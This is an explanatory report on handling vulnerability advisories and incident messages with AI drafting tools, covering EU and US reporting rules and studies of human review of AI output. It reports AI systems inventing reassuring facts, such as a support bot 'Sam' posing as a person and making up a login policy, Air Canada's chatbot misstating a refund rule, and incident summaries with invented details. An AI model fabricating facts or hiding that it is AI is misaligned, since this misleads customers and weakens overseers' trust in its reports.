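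A tool can watch for all five kinds of evidence, but it should not be able to change the date. In DefectDojo's system, the embargo date blocks publication, yet DefectDojo does not list changing that date among the edits that cancel an approval. A team using such software should check who can edit the date.

Tarn cannot lengthen an embargo on its own, because Kobler is free to publish. If the fix fails, Tarn has a good case for more time. The agencies recommend giving the researcher the fix to test, and if Kobler sees that her altered link still works on the new version, she is more likely to agree to another week. An embargo does not pause the legal deadlines for reporting attacks to authorities.

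### Correcting a published advisory

Suppose a customer tells Tarn, two days after publication, that the attack also works on version 3.9. The advisory lists only 4.0 to 4.6. Tarn could quietly change "4.0" to "3.9" on its website, but customers who had already read the page would not look again. It should do the following instead:

1. **Mark the advisory as wrong.** DefectDojo's software lets a vendor flag an error before anyone has written the correction. One person should be able to do this, because a customer on 3.9 is safer with a warning than with a false assurance.
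2. **Confirm the new fact and revise the text.** An engineer runs the attack on 3.9 and on older versions still in use. The revised text then goes through full review, since a hurried correction can contain a new mistake.
3. **State what changed and who has to act.** "Version 3.9 is also affected. If you decided not to update because of our earlier notice, update now" is more useful than a new revision number.
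4. **Write to the customers concerned.** Tarn should contact everyone who runs 3.9, starting with the customer who asked on the first day whether it was safe.
5. **Correct the CVE record and check the copies.** Tarn asks the authority that issued the number to update the record, then looks at the databases its customers use.

Tarn should also keep the original text. DefectDojo's software saves each version exactly as customers received it. If the hospital later asks why it wasn't told about 3.9, Tarn can show what the hospital had read and when.

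An advisory that was correct when published can also become out of date, for example when CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue. DefectDojo's software flags such changes, and a person must either revise the advisory or record that it is still correct. The time allowed ranges from hours if attacks have begun to weeks if the severity has fallen. Snyk uses AI agents for similar monitoring, which is a good use for them because a false alarm takes only a few minutes of an analyst's time.

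Some errors are hard to correct. If the first version contained too much detail, attackers may have saved it. If the mistake is in a database that another organisation runs, the vendor can only ask for a change. The NVD entry for the Metricbeat flaw still listed Kibana after an update on 17 June, five months after Elastic had published the correct product name.

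## Telling customers and authorities

Tarn gives every customer the same advisory, and customers then write back about their own servers. If criminals use the flaw Ines Kobler found, Tarn and the county hospital also have to inform authorities, and the hospital may have to inform patients. A language model can draft all of these messages from one ticket, but each needs different facts, and different people know them.

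### Five kinds of message

| Message | What the tool may draft | What a person must confirm | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of an urgent fix | The whole text, from the approved advisory | Affected versions, whether attacks have begun, whether the download works | Head of product security |
| Answer to "are we affected?" | A reply based on the advisory | The customer's version, settings and any special build | The owner of the rule for routine questions, an engineer for the rest |
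| Update during an incident | A summary of what has changed since the last update | Which findings are certain and which are still guesses | The person leading the response |
| Notice of a breach | The explanation, and advice to the people affected | Whose data, which data, and when | A senior manager where the data was held, after legal advice |
| Report to an authority | The answers on the form | When the company learned of the attack, where it sells the product, what the attackers did | Head of product security, with a lawyer |

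Notices of urgent fixes are the easiest to automate because people have already approved the advisories they are based on. Someone still has to check the list of recipients, because a notice won't help a hospital if it goes to a contact who left last year.

A customer who asks "Are we affected?" may want to know whether its version has the flaw or whether someone has broken in. The advisory usually lists the affected versions, but nobody can tell whether there was a break-in without reading the customer's logs. If a tool replies "version 4.7 is not affected" to a customer who updated yesterday, it is right about the version, but the customer may conclude that nobody broke in before the update.

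During an incident, the ticket fills up with early guesses, and a tool that summarises it may repeat one that the investigators have since dropped. The person leading the response therefore has to mark what is certain. A tool instructed to sound helpful may also leave out statements such as "we don't know yet, and will write again at four", which customers can plan around.

The hospital holds the patients' scans, so it has to send any breach notice about them. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, it has 72 hours to notify the data-protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the patients without undue delay. A tool can draft a clear letter, but a person has to judge the risk. Tarn has to supply facts about the attack that the hospital cannot find out on its own.

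### Google's experiment with incident summaries

An update or a breach notice usually starts from a summary of what the investigators found. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) tested how well Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash writes such summaries. They worked with 18 of Google's security analysts and 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023, including malware, phishing and exposed passwords. The model received everything in the ticket except the final summary, along with instructions to write two or three plain sentences.

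The experiment covered three kinds of summary: the original an analyst wrote at the time, one the model wrote alone, and one an analyst made by editing the model's draft.

| Compared with the analyst's original | Judges | Preferred the original | Preferred the other | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 15 analysts, 211 comparisons | 61% | 39% | Not an option |
| Model's draft, edited by an analyst | 2 other analysts, 150 comparisons | 11% | 77% | 11% |

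In the first set of comparisons, the analysts found imprecise or invented details in the model's summary 42% of the time and important omissions 35% of the time. They criticised the originals for factual errors only 4% of the time. The originals often had little detail, though, and in 41% of comparisons the analysts credited the model with relevant details. Analysts preferred the original for 79% of malware cases but were evenly split on phishing.

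Some of the model's errors would be serious in a message to customers because they were reassuring. In one summary, the model wrote that a project's owner was working to improve security, but nobody had recorded this. In another, it implied that malware had never run, although its first stage had.

Editing fixed much of this. Analysts corrected at least one fact in 59% of the 75 drafts they edited. They found editing easier than starting from scratch for 48% of the drafts and harder for 17%. But the 77% preference for edited drafts over the originals comes from two judges, and the originals were written during real incidents, when the writers may have been short of time. Analysts also wrote 67 summaries from scratch during the experiment. Comparing the edited drafts with those would have shown more clearly how much the model contributed. Of the analysts who did the editing, five thought it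 gave better summaries, five thought writing from scratch did, and three saw no difference.

Analysts took 250 seconds on average to edit a draft and 310 to write from scratch, a small saving that was not statistically significant. Google (2024) had earlier claimed that generative AI let it write summaries 51% faster, and ZenML's *Optimizing Security Incident Response with LLMs at Google* gives a 53% reduction in time for messages to executives. The experiment may understate the saving, because analysts first had to read unfamiliar tickets, which may have taken most of their time, but a team still should not count on halving its writing time.

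The analysts worried most that an invented fact would go unnoticed. Several said that checking a bad draft took more effort than writing their own. Kramer and colleagues add that tired reviewers may miss errors with business or legal consequences. One analyst also saw a risk in starting from a ready-made draft, because writing the summary made that analyst step back and check that the investigation had answered its original questions.

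Gemini 1.5 Flash is now several generations old, and a current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes. In a newer study, Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 892 forum posts, the latest from September 2025, to learn how security practitioners use language models and what they think of them. Forum posts cannot show how often a model's summary is wrong, so the study does not update Google's error rates.

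### Two automated replies that misled customers

Neither of these cases involves a vulnerability, but both show what can happen when nobody reads a reply before the customer does.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. According to the chatbot, a passenger who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after the trip.

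Air Canada refused the refund. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, and that Moffatt could have found the right rule on the other page. The tribunal rejected both arguments, holding that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

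Suppose Tarn's support bot tells the customer on version 3.9 that it is safe and links to the advisory. On the tribunal's reasoning, the link would not excuse Tarn. But the decision has limits as a guide. It does not bind courts elsewhere. Air Canada never produced the contract terms it relied on, while Tarn could produce a licence that limits its liability. Moffatt's loss was easy to calculate from two fares, whereas a Tarn customer would have to show what it would have done with a correct answer. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the case is not evidence about the accuracy of language models.

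In the second case, an AI system did make up the text. In April 2025, users of the programming tool Cursor found that it logged them out when they switched devices. When they asked support, "Sam" replied by email that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy, Fortune reported. Sam was an AI bot, and there was no new policy. The bot also explained that one device per subscription was "a core security feature", according to eWeek. Some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039*, and a cofounder acknowledged the error on Reddit.

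At Tarn, the same mistake could hide an attack. The hospital might ask why its server sent 400 scans to an unknown address at night. If a bot says this is a normal backup, the hospital stops looking, and Tarn loses what may be its first evidence that criminals are using the flaw. Like Splunk's triage tool, a support bot should need evidence before it calls a behaviour intended. Questions about behaviour that the documentation does not explain should go to a person.

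### Reporting an exploited flaw in the EU

A missed question can also cause Tarn to break the law. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital elements, which include software such as TarnDrop. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026.

They report through one platform to two recipients. One is the national computer security incident response team, or CSIRT, that coordinates such reports, and the other is ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The European Union sets these deadlines in Article 14:

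| Step | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available | Within one month after submitting the fuller notification |
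| Informing users | After becoming aware, with no set number of hours | After becoming aware, with no set number of hours |

The hours are upper limits, since each of the first two steps is due "without undue delay". A severe incident could be a break-in at Tarn that lets someone add malicious code to TarnDrop. The rest of this account covers exploited flaws.

The early warning needs to say little more than that the flaw has been exploited and, where Tarn knows them, which member states TarnDrop is available in, so a model saves almost no time in writing it. The fuller notification covers the general nature of the flaw and the attack, what Tarn has done, what users can do, and how sensitive Tarn considers the information. The final report adds the severity and impact, anything known about the attackers, and details of the fix.

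#### When the deadlines start

The first two deadlines run from the moment Tarn becomes aware of the exploitation. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law, the European Commission's test for awareness is an initial assessment that reaches a reasonable degree of certainty. The Commission's guidance is not binding, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that market surveillance authorities are expected to look to it. The reporting platform does not yet record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited flaw, so Tarn has to keep its own evidence.

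Article 14 does not settle whether a tool's assessment counts as the company's own. Suppose Tarn's support tool detects the attack in a customer's log at 2 a.m. on Saturday, and nobody reads its note until Monday. A regulator could argue that Tarn had its assessment on Saturday and missed the 24-hour deadline. Tarn would be wise to count the 24 hours from the tool's alert and to set up the alert so that it wakes someone.

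Under Article 14, the 14 days for the final report run from a "corrective or mitigating measure". Two summaries of the reporting duties, the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* and ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), mention only a "corrective measure", and ENISA's gives a patch as its example. A workaround reduces the risk, so the 14 days may start when Tarn tells customers to switch off public links, even if the patch comes later. In that case, a drafting tool that works from the summaries would calculate too late a deadline.

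The reporting duty also covers products sold before the Act applied and continues after support has ended, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. If criminals attacked version 3.9, Tarn would therefore have to report it, although it doesn't have to search its old products for flaws.

#### Who files, and who else finds out

Tarn reports to the CSIRT of the member state where it mostly makes its product security decisions. For most companies this is probably an engineering site rather than the headquarters, according to Mondaq's *It’s LIVE* (2026). *It’s LIVE* also warns that a report to the wrong CSIRT may be invalid and need resubmitting. Tarn should decide which member state applies, and record its reasons, before an attack.

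Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the platform has only a web form and no interface for other software. This helps keep a person involved, but an AI agent that controls a web browser could still fill in and submit the form, so Tarn should not give such an agent the login.

The first CSIRT normally passes the report on without delay to its counterparts wherever the product is available, so more people learn of a flaw that may have no fix. Tarn can ask the CSIRT to wait, but the Act is inconsistent about where the manufacturer should rate the sensitivity of its information. Article 14 puts the rating in the 72-hour notification, while Article 16, on delays, refers to a rating in the early warning. By hour 72, the early warning may have reached twenty countries, so if Tarn wants a delay, the head of product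 security should ask for it in the early warning and give the reasons.

Tarn must also inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users, and tell them what they can do. If Tarn takes too long, the CSIRT may inform them itself. Informing users need not mean a public announcement, according to Sorena AI's *FAQ item index* (2026), a software vendor's page that relies on the March draft of the Commission's guidance. For TarnDrop, warning every customer makes sense because they can all use the workaround.

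A manufacturer that breaks the reporting rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though small companies cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. Under Article 17, reporting does not in itself increase a company's liability. Tarn therefore has little to gain by waiting for a better draft.

#### One exploited flaw, hour by hour

In this version of the TarnDrop case, the attacks begin six weeks after Kobler's report, while version 4.7 is still in testing. The hospital writes to Tarn at nine on a Monday morning. An engineer confirms the attack two hours later, but Tarn counts from nine to avoid any argument about the difference.

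| Time | Step | Drafter | Who checks the facts | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 09:00 (hour 0) | The hospital reports strange downloads | The tool notes the resemblance to Kobler's report | Support passes it to the engineer on duty | No approval needed |
| Mon 11:00 (hour 2) | Tarn confirms the attack and records the time | The engineer | A second engineer reads the same logs | Head of product security |
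| Mon 12:00 (hour 3) | Reply to the hospital: switch off public links, keep the logs | The tool | The engineer who tested the workaround | The engineer on duty |
| Mon 15:00 (hour 6) | Warning and workaround to all customers | The tool | The same engineer, and sales for the list of recipients | Head of product security |
| Mon 17:00 (hour 8) | **Early warning**, due Tue 09:00 | A person, on the form | Sales, for the member states | Head of product security |
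| Wed 15:00 (hour 54) | **Fuller notification**, due Thu 09:00 | The tool | The engineer, against the logs and tests | Head of product security, with a lawyer |
| Fri 10:00 (hour 97) | Version 4.7, with the revised advisory | The tool | The engineers who tested the fix | Head of product security |
| Second Mon after the attack, by 15:00 | **Final report** | The tool | The engineer, and the hospital for what it lost | Head of product security, with a lawyer |

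The final report is due 14 days after Tarn sent out the workaround. Counting from version 4.7 instead would move the deadline four days later, to the Friday of that week, but the extra time is not worth a dispute with the authorities.

The deadlines run through nights and weekends, so the deputy to the head of product security must be able to approve these reports too. An attack confirmed on Friday evening requires an early warning by Saturday evening. The hospital also needs Tarn's facts in time to make its own reports.

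### Whether an AI-written notice needs a label

The EU's AI Act may require Tarn or the hospital to tell readers that a model wrote a notice. Under Article 50(4), an organisation that uses AI to generate or alter text must disclose this if the text is published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The organisation is exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Some law-enforcement uses are also exempt.

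The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. The amendments that postponed the duties of human oversight for high-risk systems left this date alone.

It is unclear whether a security advisory falls under the rule, because the Act does not define "matters of public interest". An answer to one customer falls outside the rule because it is not published. Tarn's advisory is on a public website, but it is meant for the users of one product. A notice about a flaw in software that half the country's hospitals use is more likely to count as a matter of public interest, and so is the hospital's public statement that criminals have copied patient scans.

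Tarn can avoid the question by meeting both conditions, which its approval process for advisories should already do. It only has to record who reviewed which text and state that the company is responsible for publication. It is doubtful whether Joel Adeyemi's six minutes per draft would count as "human review", and the Act doesn't say how thorough the review must be. If a tool changes a published notice overnight, nobody has reviewed the new text, so the exemption would not cover it.

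Article 50(1) matters more for a support bot. If a system talks to people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It would not be obvious from an email signed with a human name such as "Sam".

### Disclosure to investors in the United States

If Tarn were listed on an American stock exchange, it might also have to tell investors. A 2023 SEC rule requires listed companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents in Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a public filing. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The filing is due four business days after the company decides the incident is material, and the company may not put off that decision unreasonably. The filing must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its material effects on the company. The US Attorney General can allow the company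 to delay the filing for national security or public safety.

The rule covers incidents on systems the company owns or uses, so Tarn might have to file after a break-in at Tarn, but not normally after an attack on the hospital's copy of TarnDrop. A tool can collect the costs and draft the text, but senior managers and lawyers have to decide whether the incident is material, because that depends on contracts, customers and reputation as well as technical damage. The SolarWinds case shows that investors and regulators may compare such statements with what the company knew.

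### One approved sheet of facts

By Monday evening, Tarn has written to the hospital, its other customers and the authorities. If a tool used the ticket to draft each message separately, the three could contradict one another. Tarn can prevent this by keeping one sheet of approved facts and having the tool write every message using only that sheet.

| No. | Fact | Evidence | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
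| 1 | Versions 4.0 to 4.6 have the flaw | A test of each release | Everyone |
| 2 | Nobody has tested version 3.9 | The test records | Everyone |
| 3 | Attackers have used the flaw against at least one customer | The hospital's logs | Everyone, without the hospital's name |
| 4 | Switching off public links stops the attack | Kobler's script, run on a test server | Everyone |
| 5 | Tarn does not know whether attackers reached other customers | No customer but the hospital has sent logs | Everyone |
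| 6 | The attackers' network address | The hospital's logs | Authorities, and customers checking their logs |

Each entry also needs the name of the person who confirmed it, the time they did so, and a date for checking it again. The sheet should list what is still unknown, because a tool may otherwise fill in the gaps. Writing the sheet gives the person leading the response a moment to reflect, which one of Google's analysts valued.

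The tool must label every claim it writes with the number of a supporting fact from the sheet. A conventional program then checks that the fact exists, is current and may be shared with the recipient, and that any version numbers and dates in the claim match the fact exactly. If a claim has no fact number, the program stops the message. Someone can then delete the claim or find evidence and add it to the sheet.

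Suppose the tool drafts "there is no evidence that other customers were attacked" and attaches fact 5. The program lets this through because fact 5 exists and everyone is allowed to see it. But the sentence is misleading, since nobody has looked at the other customers' logs. So a person still has to compare each claim with its fact, which is much quicker than searching a whole ticket. Here, the reviewer would change the sentence to "we do not yet know whether attackers reached other customers".

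The stop would probably have helped in both cases above. Nothing in Air Canada's written rules would have supported a refund after travel, and Cursor had no device policy to cite. Kramer and colleagues suggest a similar check for incident summaries, in which the model checks that each finding traces back to a statement an analyst recorded. They did not test it, so a team that adopts the idea should plant a few false claims and count how many the check misses.

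Blocking unsupported claims does not prevent omissions, and Google's analysts found important omissions in over a third of comparisons. Tarn therefore needs a list of the facts each kind of message must include. For example, a warning to customers must contain facts 1 to 4, so the tool cannot leave out that nobody tested version 3.9.

The sheet's one real disadvantage is that a wrong entry goes into every message. If fact 4 is wrong because older links keep working, Tarn will have misinformed the hospital, all its other customers and two authorities within a day. A second engineer should therefore test fact 4 before anyone relies on it. Tarn should also log which messages used which facts. When an engineer finds that version 3.9 does have the flaw, the log will show who received fact 2, and the tool can draft a correction to each of them.

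## Organising review so that it catches errors

Tarn relies on a person to notice when the tool has wrongly refused a report, drafted an inaccurate advisory or misinformed a customer. Adding a reviewer does not guarantee that these errors will be caught, and it can make a good tool's decisions worse.

### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average results divided by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

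| People and AI together, compared with | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, when choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, when creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
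| The better of the two, where AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the two together did worse than the better of them alone. The gain for creating content could be due to chance, although the difference between creating content and making decisions was statistically significant. For Tarn, this suggests that AI is better suited to drafting advisories than to deciding which reports to refuse. But drafting an advisory also involves decisions, such as which versions to list.

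Two of the experiments used the same set-up for different tasks, and the AI alone was right 73% of the time in both. People recognised fake hotel reviews 55% of the time on their own and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. They classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time on their own and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

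Tarn should therefore measure the accuracy of its analysts and its tool separately before deciding what the analysts should review. If the tool recognises duplicates better than they do, having them approve every match may lower accuracy. Accuracy alone is not a sufficient measure, though, because it weights a lost report and a wasted hour of testing equally.

The experiments predate today's models, and their results varied widely. In over 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the task between person and AI in advance, too few to show whether that works better. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference on average, so a tool that provides explanations is not necessarily safer.

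### Automation bias among security analysts

Automation bias can lead people to follow a tool's wrong advice or to overlook a problem it did not flag, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that check code for flaws. The best measurement among security analysts comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* by Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, the maker of the agent he tested.

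The 167 professional analysts in the trial each sorted 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Fifty-two worked without AI, and 56 saw the agent's verdict and could read its explanation. The other 59 received the emails in the agent's order without knowing that AI was involved.

The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some. To create a false reassurance, he changed the verdict on a malicious email to "not malicious" and added a plausible explanation of the kind the agent gives for harmless emails. Each analyst's queue contained one false reassurance and one false alarm. He told the analysts who saw the verdicts that about 95% of "not malicious" verdicts and 80% of "malicious" ones were right.

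| What the analysts did | With the agent's verdict | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a malicious email that the agent called harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Called a harmless email malicious when the agent did | 54% | 48% |
| Recognised a harmless email that the agent also recognised | 86% | 65% |
| Recognised a malicious email that the agent also recognised | 88% | 82% |

The false reassurance made analysts nearly three times as likely to miss an attack. The false alarm had no statistically significant effect. Each analyst saw only one false reassurance, so the 46% comes from about 56 answers and is imprecise. The trial was also about emails, but an analyst at Tarn who reads "duplicate" is in a similar position to one who reads "not malicious", because in both cases agreeing with the label ends the analyst's work on that item.

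Bono concludes that analysts should not review the emails the agent classifies as harmless, since they would probably agree with the classification. Analysts who used the agent this way found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and 83% of that gain came from not reading the emails classified as harmless. Microsoft's product already closes these emails automatically.

However, the analysts did catch 54% of the attacks that the agent had called harmless. Suppose the agent finds 80% of malicious emails, as in one of his scenarios. If analysts confirm 88% of those, they find 70% of all malicious emails. If they also read the emails the agent called harmless and catch 54% of the remaining attacks, the total rises to 81%. The extra reading is worthwhile if a missed attack would do serious damage, but not if the agent misses almost nothing.

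The effort of disagreeing also affects whether reviewers correct errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI. If Joel Adeyemi can approve a refusal with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, Tarn's form encourages him to approve.

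#### Daily use in a university

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a 14-month study of a university's security operations centre. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts and built a tool that investigates alerts and drafts the closing report. Six other analysts used the tool on 108 tickets between late April and July 2026.

The analysts tended either to keep a draft almost whole or to rewrite it. The text of 59 of the closing reports was at least 95% similar to the draft, and the text of 28 was less than 75% similar. But the analysts kept the tool's verdict in only 67% of tickets and its recommendation in 69%, so analysts who copied the text did not always accept the tool's judgement.

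Most of the analysts' changes were deletions. They removed an action the tool had recommended in 34 tickets and never added one. The published figures also imply that they kept all 38 of its "benign" verdicts. Those verdicts may all have been right, but the study cannot show whether an attack got through, because the analysts had seen the verdicts and nobody rechecked the tickets independently. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that their analysts were not independent judges of the tool's accuracy.

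### What one click checks at Elastic

Elastic also uses AI agents on security alerts from its own network. At first, the agents' verdict matched the analyst's reason for closing the case about 60% of the time. The agents' summaries were long and often wrong, and reading one took longer than investigating the alert, so the analysts stopped reading them.

Elastic then began giving the agents the instructions that engineers wrote for each type of alert, personnel data such as whether the user is about to leave the company, and the outcomes of similar cases from the past 30 days. Agreement rose to 92%, and analysts now clear most alerts with one click in Slack. The "Close Case: AI Correct" button assigns the case to the analyst, fills in the closure notes, and closes it.

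The click records that an analyst accepted the verdict, but not whether she opened the case or looked at any evidence. Elastic says analysts double-check the summary first, but the agent's instructions tell it to open with one or two unhedged sentences for "an analyst who has 5 seconds". The button also fills in the closure notes, so the notes don't show what she was thinking.

Better information probably did improve the verdicts, but 60% and 92% do not measure quite the same thing. While the analysts ignored the summaries, they mostly reached their own conclusions. Once they read the agents' verdict first, it could influence their closing reason, which Elastic compares with that verdict. As an invented example, suppose the agents are right about 80 of 100 alerts, and analysts agree with those 80 verdicts and with 12 of the 20 mistakes. The dashboard would show 92% agreement, although the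 agents' accuracy is 80%. Elastic's agents may well be more accurate than that.

A mistake can also affect later cases. Elastic instructs the agents to treat the analyst's closing reason as true when they review past cases. If an analyst wrongly accepts a "false positive" verdict, the agents will use it as evidence that the next alert of that type is harmless. Analysts can mark a verdict as wrong and explain why, but this is optional and takes longer than accepting it with a click.

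Some alerts close before an analyst sees them. In a post on its wider system, Elastic explains that this happens automatically when a database query finds a harmless explanation, or when an agent reports a false positive with high confidence. The system records a reason and a tag for each automatic closure so that people can review it later. These records are a good basis for an audit, as long as somebody regularly reads a sample.

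### How much time review takes

The table compares ways of handling the 1,390 vulnerability reports that Elastic received in half a year, with each full triage taking 30 to 60 minutes. The five-minute review, the 10% share and the audit of 300 reports are assumptions.

| Arrangement | Staff hours |
|---|---|
| A person does the full triage | 695 to 1,390 |
| A person spends five minutes reviewing the tool's answer | 116 |
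| Two people each spend five minutes | 232 |
| Five-minute review, but full triage without the tool's answer for a random 10% | 174 to 243 |
| Five-minute review, plus a full recheck of 300 rejected reports | 266 to 416 |

The five-minute review saves at least 579 hours, but some errors remain. The share of final decisions that are wrong is roughly the tool's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that reviewers miss. If the tool is wrong in 15% of cases (the rate at which Elastic's tool differed from people on old reports) and reviewers miss 40% of its errors (an invented figure), then 6% of decisions, or about 83 reports, are still wrong. If reviewers missed 46%, as in Bono's trial, about 96 reports would be wrong.

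Halving either rate would reduce the 83 to about 42. Tarn can therefore compare the cost of improving the tool with the cost of improving the review. It should make this calculation separately for wrong refusals, which are harder to notice.

### What each safeguard costs

#### Judging before seeing the tool's answer

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*. At Tarn, Adeyemi would read Ines Kobler's report, record whether he thinks it is a duplicate and why, and only then see the tool's answer. If the tool's answer differed from his, he would check again.

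This takes nearly as long as working without the tool, so Tarn could do it only for a random 10% of reports and every report that describes a way into a customer's server. The random sample would also provide the independent comparison that Elastic's 92% lacks.

Tarn should record how often analysts change their minds after seeing the AI's answer. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), a study of how to explain AI verdicts to security analysts, counts these reversals automatically. Tarn would also need to know whether each reversal was right, because an analyst who changes a wrong answer to a right one is using the tool well.

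#### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

While the tool reported its findings only as text, analysts at the university tried it on just three tickets in over four weeks. The researchers then made it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted, and analysts used it on 105 more tickets by the end of July. The analysts knew that the model had not made up the screenshots because it could not create images. Banstola and colleagues do not treat this as a controlled comparison, and the ticket counts measure willingness to use the tool, not how many mistakes analysts caught.

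A reviewer has to check that evidence concerns the right machine, version or report, because genuine evidence can still be irrelevant. In one ticket, an alert linked to a page about a malware sample as background reading. The tool looked up the sample and reported it as if it had been on the user's computer. A genuine screenshot of that page would have proved nothing about the computer.

An explanation is weaker than evidence because the tool can write a convincing explanation for a wrong answer, as the false reassurances in Bono's trial showed. The analysts could also open the original email, but 46% still missed the attack. So it may help to show reviewers the evidence before the tool's verdict, or to leave out the verdict.

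Elastic instructs some of its agents to describe what happened on a computer or in an account without judging whether it was malicious. This is meant to stop one agent's interpretation from influencing the final verdict. But another agent adds a verdict before the analyst opens the case, so an agent's interpretation can still influence the analyst.

The reviewer needs more time when the tool gives no verdict. The tool still selects which evidence to show, so the screen should show Kobler's full report next to that selection.

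#### A second reviewer

If each of two reviewers misses 40% of the tool's errors and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 16%. With a tool that is wrong in 15% of cases, adding the second reviewer cuts the share of decisions that stay wrong from 6% to 2.4%. But someone who knows that a colleague has approved a draft may check it less carefully. If the second reviewer catches only a quarter of the errors the first missed, 4.5% of decisions stay wrong. The 40% and the quarter are invented for illustration.

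Reviewers should therefore record their decisions before they see each other's. Banstola and colleagues did this in their analysis, where two researchers classified the tickets separately and then discussed the ones they disagreed on. Tarn can also have the reviewers check different things, with one comparing the version list against the test records while the other tries the workaround.

This doubles the reviewing time, so Tarn should use it only for steps that are hard to undo, such as publishing an advisory. With a few advisories a month, the extra time is small.

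#### Smaller batches

Adeyemi had eighty drafts to clear in a day. At 30 to 60 minutes per report, he could properly check between eight and sixteen. Splitting the eighty into smaller batches would give him breaks but no more time, so Tarn also has to limit the daily total.

When Adeyemi reaches the limit, the tool should stop giving him drafts, and the remaining reports should wait in a queue that his manager can see. Researchers will wait longer for an answer, and urgent reports will need a way past the queue, but the manager will see that Tarn has too few analysts, which six-minute approvals would hide. The right batch size depends on the work, and Tarn can find it by comparing how many planted errors analysts catch early and late in a batch.

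Managers should also be careful about promising that a tool will save time. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of a tool for reviewing research literature, found that after brief use, 22 of 63 participants said they would accept its summaries and reports without further checks. People who expected to save more time were somewhat more willing to skip checks (correlation 0.30). The study was outside security and measured what people said they would do, not what they did.

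#### Sending uncertain cases to people

Learning to defer is a method in which a tool decides the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a person. Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres*, tested this at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. One program gives each alert a priority. A second program either accepts the priority or passes the alert to an analyst, and it learns from the analyst's answers which alerts to pass on.

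They compared this with a fixed rule that used four classifiers and passed an alert to the analyst unless at least three of them agreed. The simulation covered twelve weeks, with about 400 alerts an hour from one of two public datasets. There was one analyst, who had 48 minutes an hour to review alerts.

| Result for critical alerts | UNSW-NB15 dataset | CICIDS2017 dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no analyst | 84.1% | 62.4% |
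| Accuracy with the fixed rule | 86.4% | 60.0% |
| Accuracy with learned deferral | 97.7% | 100% |
| Share of alerts that learned deferral got to | 99.7% | 63% |

The accuracy figures for both kinds of deferral cover only the alerts that the deferral program had time to process. On CICIDS2017, the other 37% of critical alerts kept the priority they were first given, which was right 62.4% of the time. Accuracy over all critical alerts was therefore about 86%. Across all severity levels, learned deferral processed only 10% of the alerts in that dataset.

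The program learned to use the analyst's time better on at least one dataset, UNSW-NB15, where the alerts it passed to the analyst fell from 16 an hour near the start to 10 near the end.

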